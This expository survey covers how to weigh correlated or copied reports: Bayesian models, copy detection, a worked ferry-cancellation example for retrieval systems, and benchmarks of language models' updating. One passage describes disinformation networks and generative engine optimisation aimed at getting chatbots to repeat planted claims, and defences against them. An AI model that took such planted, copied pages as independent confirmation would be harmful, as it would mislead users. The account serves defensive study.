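The rule is close for three reports but overstates the value of larger groups. At a correlation of 0.3, the source's hidden answer is right only 75% of the time, so even a thousand unanimous reports of it are worth no more than 1.77 independent ones, while the rule gives 3.3. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that a group of dependent experts is worth some smaller number of independent ones, but in some cases it can only put bounds on that number.

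Bara tested the effect of adding AI agents without adding evidence. A small Haiku-class model from Anthropic read short memos about fictional companies and worked out each company's total quarterly revenue, which the memos didn't state directly. The figures in each memo were somewhat inaccurate. Bara used several formulas to combine the model's answers and checked how often the resulting 95% intervals contained the true revenue.

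With one reading of one memo, a formula that treated answers as independent gave intervals that contained the truth 94.0% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, its intervals contained the truth only 26.3% of the time. They had narrowed as if each reading were a separate memo. When 16 answers came from 16 different memos, the formula worked about as well as one that accounted for which memo each answer came from, and the intervals from both contained the truth 92.7% of the time.

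A formula that allowed for the error in the shared memo, but assumed that the model's mistakes were independent between readings, still fell to 85.0% at worst. The model tended to repeat its mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. A formula that also allowed for this correlation gave between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of readings. On Bara's estimates, the combined correlation from the memo and the model is 0.81. Under the Clemen–Winkler rule, this makes 32 readings worth about 1.2 independent reports.

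Bara tested this last correction after seeing the simpler formula fail, although the estimate of 0.72 came from separate data. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of invented memo. Other models may repeat themselves less, and the correlation could be lower between agents built on different models.

### Is a second source better than asking the first one again?

Bovens and Hartmann found that, in their model, one report from each of two sources does not always support a claim more strongly than two reports from the same source. This seems to conflict with the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which scientists and philosophers widely accept. The thesis holds that more varied evidence supports a claim more strongly, other things being equal.

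Suppose sources report directly on the claim, the agent's trust in each source is *r* = 0.2, and a randomising source affirms a claim with probability *a* = 0.2. If the agent asks a source twice, the source makes a new observation each time, or a new guess if it is a randomiser.

| Who affirms the claim twice | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
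| One source, asked twice | 0.232 | 0.032 | 7.25 |
| Two independent sources | 0.130 | 0.026 | 5.06 |

Two independent sources are slightly less likely to both affirm a false claim than one source is to affirm it twice, because both would have to be randomisers. But they are also much less likely to both affirm a true claim. A single source that is reliable the first time is reliable the second time too, whereas two sources must both be reliable, or at least one must guess correctly. The same effect appears in the agent's trust. With a prior of 0.5 in the claim, two affirmations by one source raise trust in that source from 0.2 to 0.76, because a randomiser would rarely say yes twice. One affirmation from each of two sources raises trust in each to only 0.46.

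One source beats two when

*r*/(1 − *r*) < 1 − 2*a*

so the agent must trust the sources less than 0.5 and a randomiser must say yes less than half the time. At the usual default of *a* = 0.5, two sources always win. And a website that reprints its own story does not qualify as a source asked twice, since it makes no new observation.

In Bovens and Hartmann's original network, where the reports concern a testable consequence of a hypothesis, the condition for one source to support the hypothesis more than two sources do is the same if both reports are about one consequence. If one source tests two different consequences, a second positive result can lower the agent's credence in the hypothesis. Suppose a test kit checks for two markers, each raised in 30% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. The agent thinks the kit has a 0.2 probability of working, and a kit that doesn't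 work reports "raised" 80% of the time. Starting from 0.5, the agent's credence in the disease rises to 0.515 after the first positive result, then falls to 0.508 after the second. By then the agent's trust in the kit has fallen to 0.02, because two raised markers are unlikely even in someone with the disease, while a broken kit often reports both as raised. This drop in credence in the disease would not happen if the two results came from separate kits.

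Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, describes the dispute that followed. In 2013 Claveau argued that an unreliable instrument is usually broken in a consistent way, so it always affirms or always denies. A broken source that has affirmed once will certainly affirm again, so consulting it again is pointless. With the numbers above, two affirmations from one source have a ratio of 2.25, the same as a single affirmation, while affirmations from two sources still reach 5.06. In Claveau's model, two sources give stronger support than one in every case. The disagreement is therefore about how an unreliable source behaves when consulted again, which differs between a guessing witness and a miscalibrated thermometer.

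Claveau also let sources be partly dependent, on a scale from 0 (in effect one source) to 1 (fully independent), and found that making them more independent could weaken the evidence. Suppose each source is reliable with probability 0.05, always says yes with probability 0.9 and always says no with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio for two affirmations is 1.056 at 0, dips to 1.052 at 0.2 and reaches 1.114 at 1. Landes blames the scale, which has two inconsistencies, and shows that such dips disappear with a simpler measure of dependence. The dip in this example does depend on the measure. If the joint probabilities move in a straight line between the two extremes, the ratio is 1.066 at 0.2 and never dips.

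In a 2020 paper, Barbara Osimani and Landes kept the idea of an inconsistent source but made it more realistic. Their reliable sources sometimes err, and their unreliable ones lean towards yes, as sponsored research may. Two reports from one source can again support a claim more than one report from each of two sources. But for two direct affirmations, a short calculation shows that this happens only when a yes from a biased source is stronger evidence than a yes from a reliable one. For example, the biased source might affirm 90% of true claims and 12% of false ones, while the reliable source affirms 50% and 10%. It is doubtful that anyone would call the second source more reliable. So the thesis has exceptions, but an agent will usually be right to look for a new source.

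### Followers who repeat an expert

People who agree with an expert may just be repeating the expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice facing two rival experts should side with the one who has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement seems to add no evidence, even though they are exactly as accurate as the guru.

His argument uses Bayes' rule. If X is the expert and Y the supporter, the likelihood ratio for both affirmations is X's own ratio multiplied by

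P(Y affirms | X affirms and the claim is true) / P(Y affirms | X affirms and the claim is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the second factor is 1. The factor is also 1 for a follower who agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same for X's true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. That might be because Y saw the event separately, or because Y examined X's reasons and looked for objections that X had missed.

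The smaller of two camps can therefore have the better evidence, if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. Goldman argues, for example, that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice should assume experts are independent unless there is evidence against it, which would let the novice count them. Goldman replied that experts in one field very often share influences, so independence is a poor default.

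In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the view more people hold is often a bad idea, but he rejects the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. He thinks Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and finds the guru example and others like it unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people can rely on someone else's word critically, by checking whether that person deserves trust and watching for contrary evidence.

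A follower's choice of expert can be evidence. Suppose the agent thinks X is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or a coin-tosser, so X's affirmation has a likelihood ratio of 3. Y never studies the claim but is good at choosing whom to follow, and repeats X with probability 0.8 if X is reliable and 0.4 if X is a coin-tosser. The likelihood ratio for both affirmations is then 5, because Y's agreement makes it more likely that X is reliable, which in turn supports the claim. This is consistent with Goldman's formula, since such a follower is more likely to agree with X when X is right. Someone who copies an opinion word for word in this way can therefore add evidence, but only if the agent is unsure how reliable the expert is.

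### Sources with the same training

Experts who never talk to each other may still have learned the same mistakes from the same teachers. The network can represent this with a node for the quality of their shared training, placed above the nodes for each source's reliability. Suppose a school is equally likely to be good or bad, and 90% of a good school's graduates are reliable, compared with 10% of a bad school's. Reliable graduates are always right, and unreliable ones answer by tossing a coin. If two graduates affirm a claim, their joint likelihood ratio is 9 if they attended different schools and 5.9 if they attended the same one.

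Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested how people respond when sources share a background. They asked 100 online participants about an unlikely event, a crash in the British stock market within six months, and a likely one, growth in Norway's salmon population. In each case, three experts said in turn that they were completely certain it would happen. Participants then learned that all three had attended the same school and used the same models, and gave new ratings, once assuming the school was excellent and once assuming it was poor.

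| Average rating, from 0 to 1 | Before any report | After three reports | Same excellent school | Same poor school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a stock market crash | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Trust in the economists | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Belief in salmon growth | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the biologists | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Participants lost trust in the first economist after the surprising prediction of a crash, then regained it as other experts agreed, although the first had said nothing more. The Bovens–Hartmann model predicts both changes.

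The large drops for the poor school are weak evidence about dependence, because participants had also just learned that the experts were badly trained. The excellent school is a better test, because news of good training should raise trust. Belief still fell from 0.65 to 0.55, which suggests that people discounted the economists for their shared background. However, the corresponding falls for salmon were very small, and the published comparisons don't separately test the ratings for the excellent school against those given just before.

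The experiment can't show whether the discount was the right size, because participants weren't asked how often an unreliable expert would predict a crash. If they assumed half the time, a crash prediction from an economist trusted at 0.64 would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, and three independent predictions should have raised a credence from 0.29 to 0.97. The average participant's credence rose by about as much as one prediction would justify, possibly because they suspected from the start that economists think alike.

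### How shared errors reveal copying

An agent often can't tell from two matching reports whether one source copied the other. In an example from Bara, two sources that are each right 70% of the time affirm the same claim. From a prior of 0.5, the correct credence is 0.70 if one copied the other and 0.84 if they are independent. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must be wrong by at least 0.07 in at least one case.

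Similar wording is also an unreliable sign that reports share a source. Bara took sets of four reports, each set based on either one memo or four, and rewrote the accompanying explanations in similar or dissimilar styles. A program that grouped reports by text similarity should have found more groups in the sets based on four memos. Going from one memo to four changed the average number of groups by 0.04, while changing the style changed it by 1.4. The rewriting was deliberately artificial, so ordinary documents may mislead such a program less.

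A longer record gives the agent more to go on. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, observe that two accurate sources will naturally share many true values, since a question usually has one right answer. It has many wrong ones, so sharing several of these is suspicious. Teachers use the same reasoning when two pupils hand in identical mistakes. In this example, only source 1 is right about where all five computer scientists work:

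| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | University of Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | University of Washington |
| 4 | MIT | University of Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | University of Washington |
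| 5 | Microsoft | University of Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | University of Washington |

Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and a majority vote gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Comparing two sources' answers can help detect the copying. If an independent source errs 20% of the time, with five wrong answers equally likely, and a copier copies 80% of its entries, then each true value the two sources share multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 1.2, each shared false value by 20, and each disagreement by 0.2. Sources 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones, which multiplies the odds by about 12,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and disagree twice, which multiplies them by 0.07.

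The agent doesn't know which values are false, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the truth and estimating who copied, much like Dawid and Skene's. It has to consider copying from the first round, because otherwise the copied errors win the vote and then look like shared truths. Even a source that certainly copies 80% of its entries keeps a fifth of a vote on each.

*Data Fusion* (2015), by the same three researchers, adds a way to help tell which of two sources copied from the other. If a source's accuracy on the entries they share is very different from its accuracy elsewhere, it probably copied the shared entries. The paper also reports a test on 877 online bookshops that listed the authors of 1,263 computer science books. The researchers checked 100 of the books against their covers. Majority voting found the right authors for 71% of them. This rose to 79% when the method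 allowed for the shops' accuracy, to 83% when it allowed for copying instead, and to 89% when it allowed for both, along with the similarity between lists of names. Being copied often did not indicate accuracy, since a vote among the ten most copied shops was right for only 58% of the books.

Like Lewis's argument about witnesses, the method depends on different sources making different errors. If everyone who errs makes the same error, a shared false value multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 20. An agent that kept using 20 would wrongly conclude that honest sources were copying when they only shared a popular misconception. Copies of a source that makes no errors are also hard to detect from a single snapshot of the data. Li and colleagues describe another method for data that change, which examines how sources update their entries over time.

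### What to do when the dependence is unknown

Engineers who combine sensor readings have rules for cases where they can't estimate the correlation. The best known, *covariance intersection*, takes a weighted average of the estimates' precisions (one divided by the variance) instead of adding them. The stated precision of the combined estimate then never exceeds what the readings support, whatever their correlation. If two readings are equally precise, the combination is no more precise than either. Shao and colleagues describe similar rules for other ways of representing belief, including a "cautious rule" for evidence that may overlap. Under all of these rules, combining a report with a copy of itself changes nothing.

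An agent that counts each source once discards real evidence when the reports are independent. In the yes-or-no model above, its credence after three agreeing reports is 0.65, which is correct for copies, but it should be 0.86 if the reports' errors are independent. Shao and colleagues measured this loss for two sources that each make three reports, with a rule that uses only the first report from each. The average squared distance from the correct credence was 0.045 with independent errors, equivalent to being off by about 0.21. It fell to 0.012 at a correlation of 0.6 and to zero for copies. Using each source's majority answer instead of its first report cut the loss with independent errors to 0.019. Whether language models follow or need such rules has to be tested separately.

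An agent can average over the possibilities if it has even a rough idea of how likely copying is. Suppose two sources that are each right 80% of the time affirm a claim, and the second is as likely to be copying the first as to be independent. The likelihood ratio for the two reports together is 0.72/0.12 = 6, much closer to the 4 for a copy than to the 16 for independent reports. The possibility of copying matters more as the number of reports grows. Ten independent affirmations from such sources have a ratio of about a million, but if there is a 1% chance that nine of them are copies of the first, the ratio is only 57.

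## What do the models recommend for weighing retrieved documents?

An AI system that answers from retrieved pages rarely knows which pages copied one another or how accurate their authors are, so its answer can look better supported than it is. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, several of the cited pages had the same origin. In another 12.5%, the assistant retrieved conflicting evidence but did not acknowledge the conflict.

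### A procedure, worked on five documents

Suppose somebody asks whether a ferry company has cancelled its winter service to an island. The system has a prior of 0.5 and retrieves five pages. Three newspaper sites reprint one wire story saying that the company has cancelled, from an agency that is right 80% of the time. A local blog that is right 60% of the time agrees. The company's own page, which is right 90% of the time, says that the ferry is running. The Bayesian models suggest these steps:

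1. *Isolate the claim.* The system writes down one statement that a page can affirm or deny, including the place and date: "the company has cancelled this winter's ferry". A page about last winter's timetable is not a denial.
2. *Trace each report to its origin.* All three newspapers credit the same agency. The blogger describes a visit to the harbour.
3. *Group the documents by origin.* The five pages come from three origins. Anything the user asserts would be a further report, with its own trust.
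4. *Set trust by source and topic.* The figures of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 should describe reports about local transport, if the system has such records.
5. *Combine one likelihood ratio per origin.* The agency contributes 4, the blog 1.5 and the company's denial 1/9. The product is 0.67, so the credence falls to 0.40. Counting every page would give 4 × 4 × 4 × 1.5 ÷ 9 = 10.7, a credence of 0.91.
6. *Revise trust.* Suppose each trust figure rests on ten past reports. The agency was right in 8 of them and is right this time with probability 0.40, so its new trust is 8.4/11, or 0.76. The blog falls to 0.58 and the company to 0.87. The system saves these figures for later questions, since using them to weigh the same reports again would be pre-screening.
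7. *Report the remaining uncertainty.* The answer should say that the sources conflict and that the balance slightly favours the ferry running. It can also say what would help. One more independent source that is right 80% of the time would move the credence to 0.73 or 0.14.

Zhao and colleagues grade answers with a checklist that follows an order similar to the procedure above. Source authority and recency matter only after the checks for independence and conflict. The checklist produces a grade from 1 to 7 for how well an answer handles evidence, whereas the procedure produces a credence.

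Tracing origins is probably the hardest step. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to another outlet. Of the 150 linked pairs they labelled, 52 shared agency copy, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages. A system that looks only for agency credits would miss many of the real links.

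Rewording makes an article's origin harder to trace. The same text comparison caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that the language model phi4 had rewritten. Checking whether a later article added new names, numbers or quotations caught 91% of those rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognised 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add new details. The number of origins that software finds is therefore best treated as a maximum. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone who controls a page's text can fake its stated origin, so the system can't rely on that either.

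### Which inputs decide the verdict

The table shows what happens to the credence of 0.40 when one input changes by 0.05.

| Input | Value used | Credence if the input is 0.05 lower | Credence if it is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the ferry company | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Trust in the wire agency | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Trust in the blog | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

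Only the change in trust in the company reverses the verdict. When trust is close to 1, a small change in it produces a large change in the odds. Raising trust from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the strength of a report from 9 to 19, while raising trust from 0.60 to 0.65 increases the strength only from 1.5 to 1.9. A system with limited time should therefore check its most trusted source first, for example by finding out when the company last updated its page.

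Grouping the three newspapers matters more than any of these changes, but the system doesn't have to be certain that grouping them is right. The credence stays below 0.5 unless the system assigns at least a 46% probability that the newspapers investigated separately.

### What the models leave open

The models don't provide a starting level of trust for an unknown site. If trust in the blog starts anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the final credence can be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.51. Merdes and colleagues found that later reports don't remove the effect of this starting value. A sensible choice is the hit rate of similar sites that somebody has checked, but this requires deciding which sites are similar.

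Reliability also differs by topic. Li and colleagues describe methods that treat one website as several sources, one for each kind of information. Suppose a site was right in 88 of 90 checked reports on sport and 2 of 10 on medicine. Its overall rate is 90%, but its medical rate is 20%. If the system counts the overall rate as ten earlier medical reports, it estimates the site's reliability on medicine as (9 + 2)/20 = 0.55. If it counts the overall rate as a hundred reports, the estimate is 0.84. How many reports the overall rate should count as depends on how much accuracy usually varies between topics, which the system has to learn from other sites.

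When a question has more than two possible answers, the same sources can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the question is when the ferry service began, with ten equally likely years. The agency and the blog independently say 1931, and the company says 1932. Each source names the right year as often as before, and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine. The credence in 1931 is then 0.85, whereas the answer backed by the same two sources had a credence of only 0.40 in the yes-or-no version. With *k* possible answers, the odds of 1931 against 1932 are 2(*k* − 1)/3, which grow with *k* for the same reason that agreement was stronger evidence with a longer list of suspects. A popular misconception about the year would shrink this advantage, as with the notorious suspect. A full description of an "80% reliable" source therefore includes what it says in the other 20% of cases.

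### Pages that a search engine chose

The likelihood ratio for a retrieved page should be the probability that such a page would be written and retrieved if the claim is true, divided by that probability if the claim is false. Newspapers report cancelled ferries but seldom report ferries that run normally, so finding no article that says "the ferry is running" is weak evidence of a cancellation.

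*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, uses the Monty Hall puzzle to illustrate the general problem. A car is behind one of three doors. The player picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the player considers only that the car is not behind door 3, the other two doors seem equally likely. But the host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If he would have chosen at random in that case, door 2 is now twice as likely as door 1. Updating on the content of a message alone is correct only if the agent was equally likely to receive that message in every situation where it is true.

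Search results often break this condition. Suppose several independent sources, each right 80% of the time, have written about the ferry. A user searches for "winter ferry cancelled", and if at least three pages affirm the cancellation, the search engine returns three of them.

| Sources that wrote about the ferry | Likelihood ratio of three affirming pages | Credence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
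| 3 | 64 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.56 |

With 20 sources, at least three will probably affirm the cancellation even if it never happened. If the engine had picked three pages regardless of their answer, the ratio would be 64 in every row. A system that doesn't know how many pages the engine passed over can only place the credence between 0.5 and 0.98. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* defends this kind of caution and recommends staying undecided when the answer depends on a completely unknown selection rule.

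A second search, this time for denials, can help a great deal. Suppose there are ten sources. If the second search also finds three pages, the two results cancel out. If it can find only two denials, the other eight sources must affirm the claim, and the ratio is 4⁶, or 4,096.

The searcher's own opinion also affects what the search finds. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this effect. People's prior beliefs influenced their search terms, and narrow search algorithms then limited how much they changed their minds. Prompting people to correct for this themselves did little, but people updated more when Leung and Urminsky made a search engine and a chatbot return broader results.

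Language models may have a similar problem. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a hypothesis before they began searching. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol missed contrary evidence mainly because their searches didn't return it. Qwen3-Next tended not to open it, and Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax went wrong after opening it. The result for Luna and Sol is hard to interpret because the search tool matched words, so any query that repeated the hypothesis would bring up pages supporting it. The user gets one-sided results whether the model or the search tool is responsible.

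*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the ranking of search results affects which studies models read. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct searched for studies on 200 medical review questions, in four rounds per question. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. The same studies were always available, but showing supporting studies first instead of opposing ones changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24.

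Their correction predicts the score of every available study, including the unread ones. It then compares the predictions with the actual scores of the studies the model read, and gives more weight to errors on studies that the model was unlikely to open. This reduced the effect of ranking to 0.15. When some documents can't be reached, the method gives a range for the average. If a quarter of them can't be reached and the rest average 0.4, the true average is between 0.05 and 0.55. However, the correction requires a known set of documents and a log of how likely the system was to choose each one, which an ordinary web search doesn't provide.

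### Authors who write for the system

Some authors want language models to repeat their claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported on Pravda, a network of 150 sites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Grouping documents by origin is the natural defence, since many of the sites' pages are copies.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts based on Kremlin disinformation. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the Pravda citations were in answers to very specific prompts on matters that mainstream outlets had not covered, so they blame "data voids", topics with little reliable coverage, more than deliberate manipulation. A Bayesian system should respond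 similarly in both cases. If the only people who would write about a claim would assert it whether or not it was true, finding their pages is no evidence, and the system should stay at its prior.

Companies also rewrite pages so that AI search tools will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models this as a repeated game in which page authors adapt to the platform's defences. The platform can penalise pages that show signs of manipulation, such as a promotional style. In simplified form, the best penalty is proportional to *B* − *k*ρ, or zero if that is negative. *B* measures how much a penalty reduces the exposure of the targeted pages, ρ is the correlation between manipulation and quality, and *k* reflects the harm of demoting good pages by mistake. The platform should therefore penalise a suspicious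 style less when good pages also use it, and not at all if the correlation is high enough.

The same reasoning applies to signs of quality. Suppose 60% of careful pages and 20% of careless ones include exact figures. Exact figures then have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of care. Once careless authors learn to invent figures, and 60% of their pages include them too, the ratio falls to 1. Signs that are hard to fake, such as a long record of correct reports, should stay useful for longer.

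Xu and colleagues propose rewarding authors for making checkable facts more prominent. In their example, a page about earphones earns credit for battery life and weight but not for the phrase "industry-leading". Honest authors can benefit from this, but the check compares the rewritten page with its earlier version. An author whose original page gave a false battery life could still earn credit for displaying it more clearly, so the platform would also need to check facts against independent sources.

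### When reputation is a fair prior

A system with no track record for a site still needs a prior, and the outlet's reputation may be the best evidence it has. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties say. Either can be a reasonable prior if it predicts accuracy on the topic. Hwang and colleagues object that reputation may not reflect reliability and is little help with obscure sources.

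Reputation becomes a shortcut when it keeps its influence after better evidence has arrived. It can also be counted twice. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a reliability score for its type of source, so a document with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 (0.45) ranks below one with 0.6 and 0.8 (0.48). If the language model also gives extra weight to prestigious sources, the less reliable source is discounted again in the answer. If that source denies a claim, its low ranking may keep the model from seeing the denial at all.

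An experimenter can separate a reasonable prior from a shortcut by adding a track record. Suppose a system trusts a famous outlet at 0.8 and an unknown one at 0.6, each with the weight of ten past reports. It then sees 40 checked reports from each outlet on the relevant topic:

| Record shown | Trust in the famous outlet | Trust in the unknown outlet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both right in 30 of 40 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
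| Famous right in 24 of 40, unknown in 36 of 40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

If the system uses reputation as a prior, showing it equal track records for both outlets should shrink the gap from 0.20 to 0.04, and giving the unknown outlet a better record should put it ahead. If the gap barely changes, the system is using reputation as a shortcut. Without track records, an experimenter can't tell a prior from a shortcut, so preferring a famous outlet to an unknown blog is not a fault in itself. The experimenter should also show the same records without names, in case the system ignores track records or doubts that they are genuine.

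The prior should also be accurate, which means checking whether famous outlets are right more often. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) uses 132 news sites in its experiments, with 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two of reliability. This design lets an experimenter see whether a model follows popularity or reliability when they conflict.

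### Simple rules or the full calculation?

The argument for simple rules is that most of these inputs are guesses. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* said in 2014 that the assumptions and complicated settings of such methods made them hard to use on the web. In simulations by Merdes and colleagues, an agent that never revised its trust was almost as accurate as those that did. Even a theoretically correct adjustment can increase error when there is little evidence. In an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a standard correction for selection had an average error of 0.189, compared with 0.174 for a plain average of the studies read. Their own method reduced the error to 0.158 by applying only part of the correction. Journalists manage with the rule that a story needs two independent sources.

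But simple rules give different answers about the ferry. Counting one vote per origin gives two to one for a cancellation, while following the most trusted source means concluding that the ferry is running. A third rule is to keep the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this rule as part of a system called ReliabilityRAG. Without weights, it would discard the ferry company's page even after the copies are merged. None of these rules gives a credence, so the user can't tell how close the verdict was.

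The two-source rule also depends on recognising every copy. In a news stream simulated by Metales and colleagues, the rule accepted 57% of the lies that appeared as one report and ten copies. Their software recognised each copy with probability 0.92, so the chance that at least one of the ten passed as a second source was 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%. An attacker can raise that chance by publishing more copies. The rule would always accept a lie that two sources told without copying each other. It also rejected half of the true claims in the simulation, because they had only one independent source.

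With three origins, the full calculation is a short multiplication, so a simple rule saves little work. The hard parts are tracing origins and estimating trust, which good simple rules also require. A reasonable compromise is to use a few rough levels of trust, count one report per origin, and check whether small changes would alter the verdict. Lowering trust in the company from 0.90 to 0.85 changes the verdict on the ferry, so the system should tell the user that the evidence is divided.

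## Can language models compute the correct update when told the reliabilities?

Weighing the ferry reports required estimating how reliable each source was and combining those estimates correctly. A language model could be good at one and bad at the other. If experimenters give the model every number, it doesn't have to estimate reliability from the sources' names and style, so any gap between its answer and the one Bayes' rule gives is a mistake in the calculation.

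### A test with every number disclosed

Shao and colleagues ran such a test with a hidden yes-or-no state. They told a model the prior probability of a yes, which was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and then gave it six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right.

Each source followed the yes-or-no model described earlier, with one private answer that its reports might garble. The two private answers were independent once the state was fixed. The researchers moved errors between the private answers and the garbling, which changed how strongly one source's reports were correlated without changing the 65%:

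| Correlation between one source's reports | Private answer right | Report garbles it | Likelihood ratio of three that agree | Worth in independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 6.41 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 2.87 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.86 | 1 |

The last column repeats the values given earlier for three agreeing reports. The value 1.70 is for a source that says yes three times when the correlation is 0.3. If the true state is yes, either the source's private answer was right and all three reports matched it (0.749 × 0.801³ = 0.385), or its private answer was wrong and all three reports reversed it (0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.002). The total is 0.387. If the true state is no, the same calculation with 0.749 and 0.251 swapped gives 0.135, so the likelihood ratio is 2.87. One report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, and 1.86 raised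 to the power 1.70 is 2.87.

At a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds 0.53 times as much evidence as an independent report would, and the third adds 0.18 times as much. At a correlation of 0.6, the second adds 0.24 times as much and the third only 0.03, because the first two reports already leave little doubt about the private answer.

A source that says yes twice and no once provides exactly as much evidence as a single yes, at any correlation between its reports below 1. A model that discounted every source with several reports would therefore get these cases wrong.

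In one case with a prior of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3, one source said yes three times and the other said yes, no, yes. This evidence is worth 2.70 reports in favour of yes, which gives a credence of 0.84. An agent that ignored the correlation would count a net four reports for yes and reach 0.92.

### What the models did with the numbers

Shao and colleagues put 2,976 such cases to each model, stating the garbling rates, the correlation and the source of every report. They then worked out from the answers how much weight each model gave to a source whose three reports agreed:

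| Model | Reasoning setting | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Adaptive thinking, low effort | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low effort | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Thinking disabled | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 2,974 cases and Sol in 2,975. Both did about as well in a smaller test with reports that were right 70% of the time. When the researchers replaced a new report with a copy or a paraphrase and marked its origin, both models correctly gave it almost no extra weight.

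Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing sources too much weight, and double counting explains only part of its error. A model that ignored the correlation would have given them a weight of 3 in every column. Haiku gave them 3.9 even when the reports were independent, so it was also exaggerating the strength of the evidence. Luna gave the reports too little weight, and in 1,578 of its 2,972 valid answers it returned the prior. The weights for these two models are rough summaries, because no fixed set of weights fits their answers closely.

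Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B, overcounted like Haiku. When the correlation was 1, three reports should have counted as one, but Qwen counted them as 3.4 and Gemma as 5.5.

The main test didn't show whether Opus and Sol succeeded because of reasoning or because they are the more capable models. A follow-up on 998 of the cases gives better evidence. Haiku's hidden thinking was off, but it could still write out its working before answering. When the researchers told it not to, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75. Sol got the same instruction and remained exact in 996 of 997 valid answers, but it still produced about as many tokens as before, presumably nearly all of them hidden reasoning.

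### Why an instruction to count each source once can backfire

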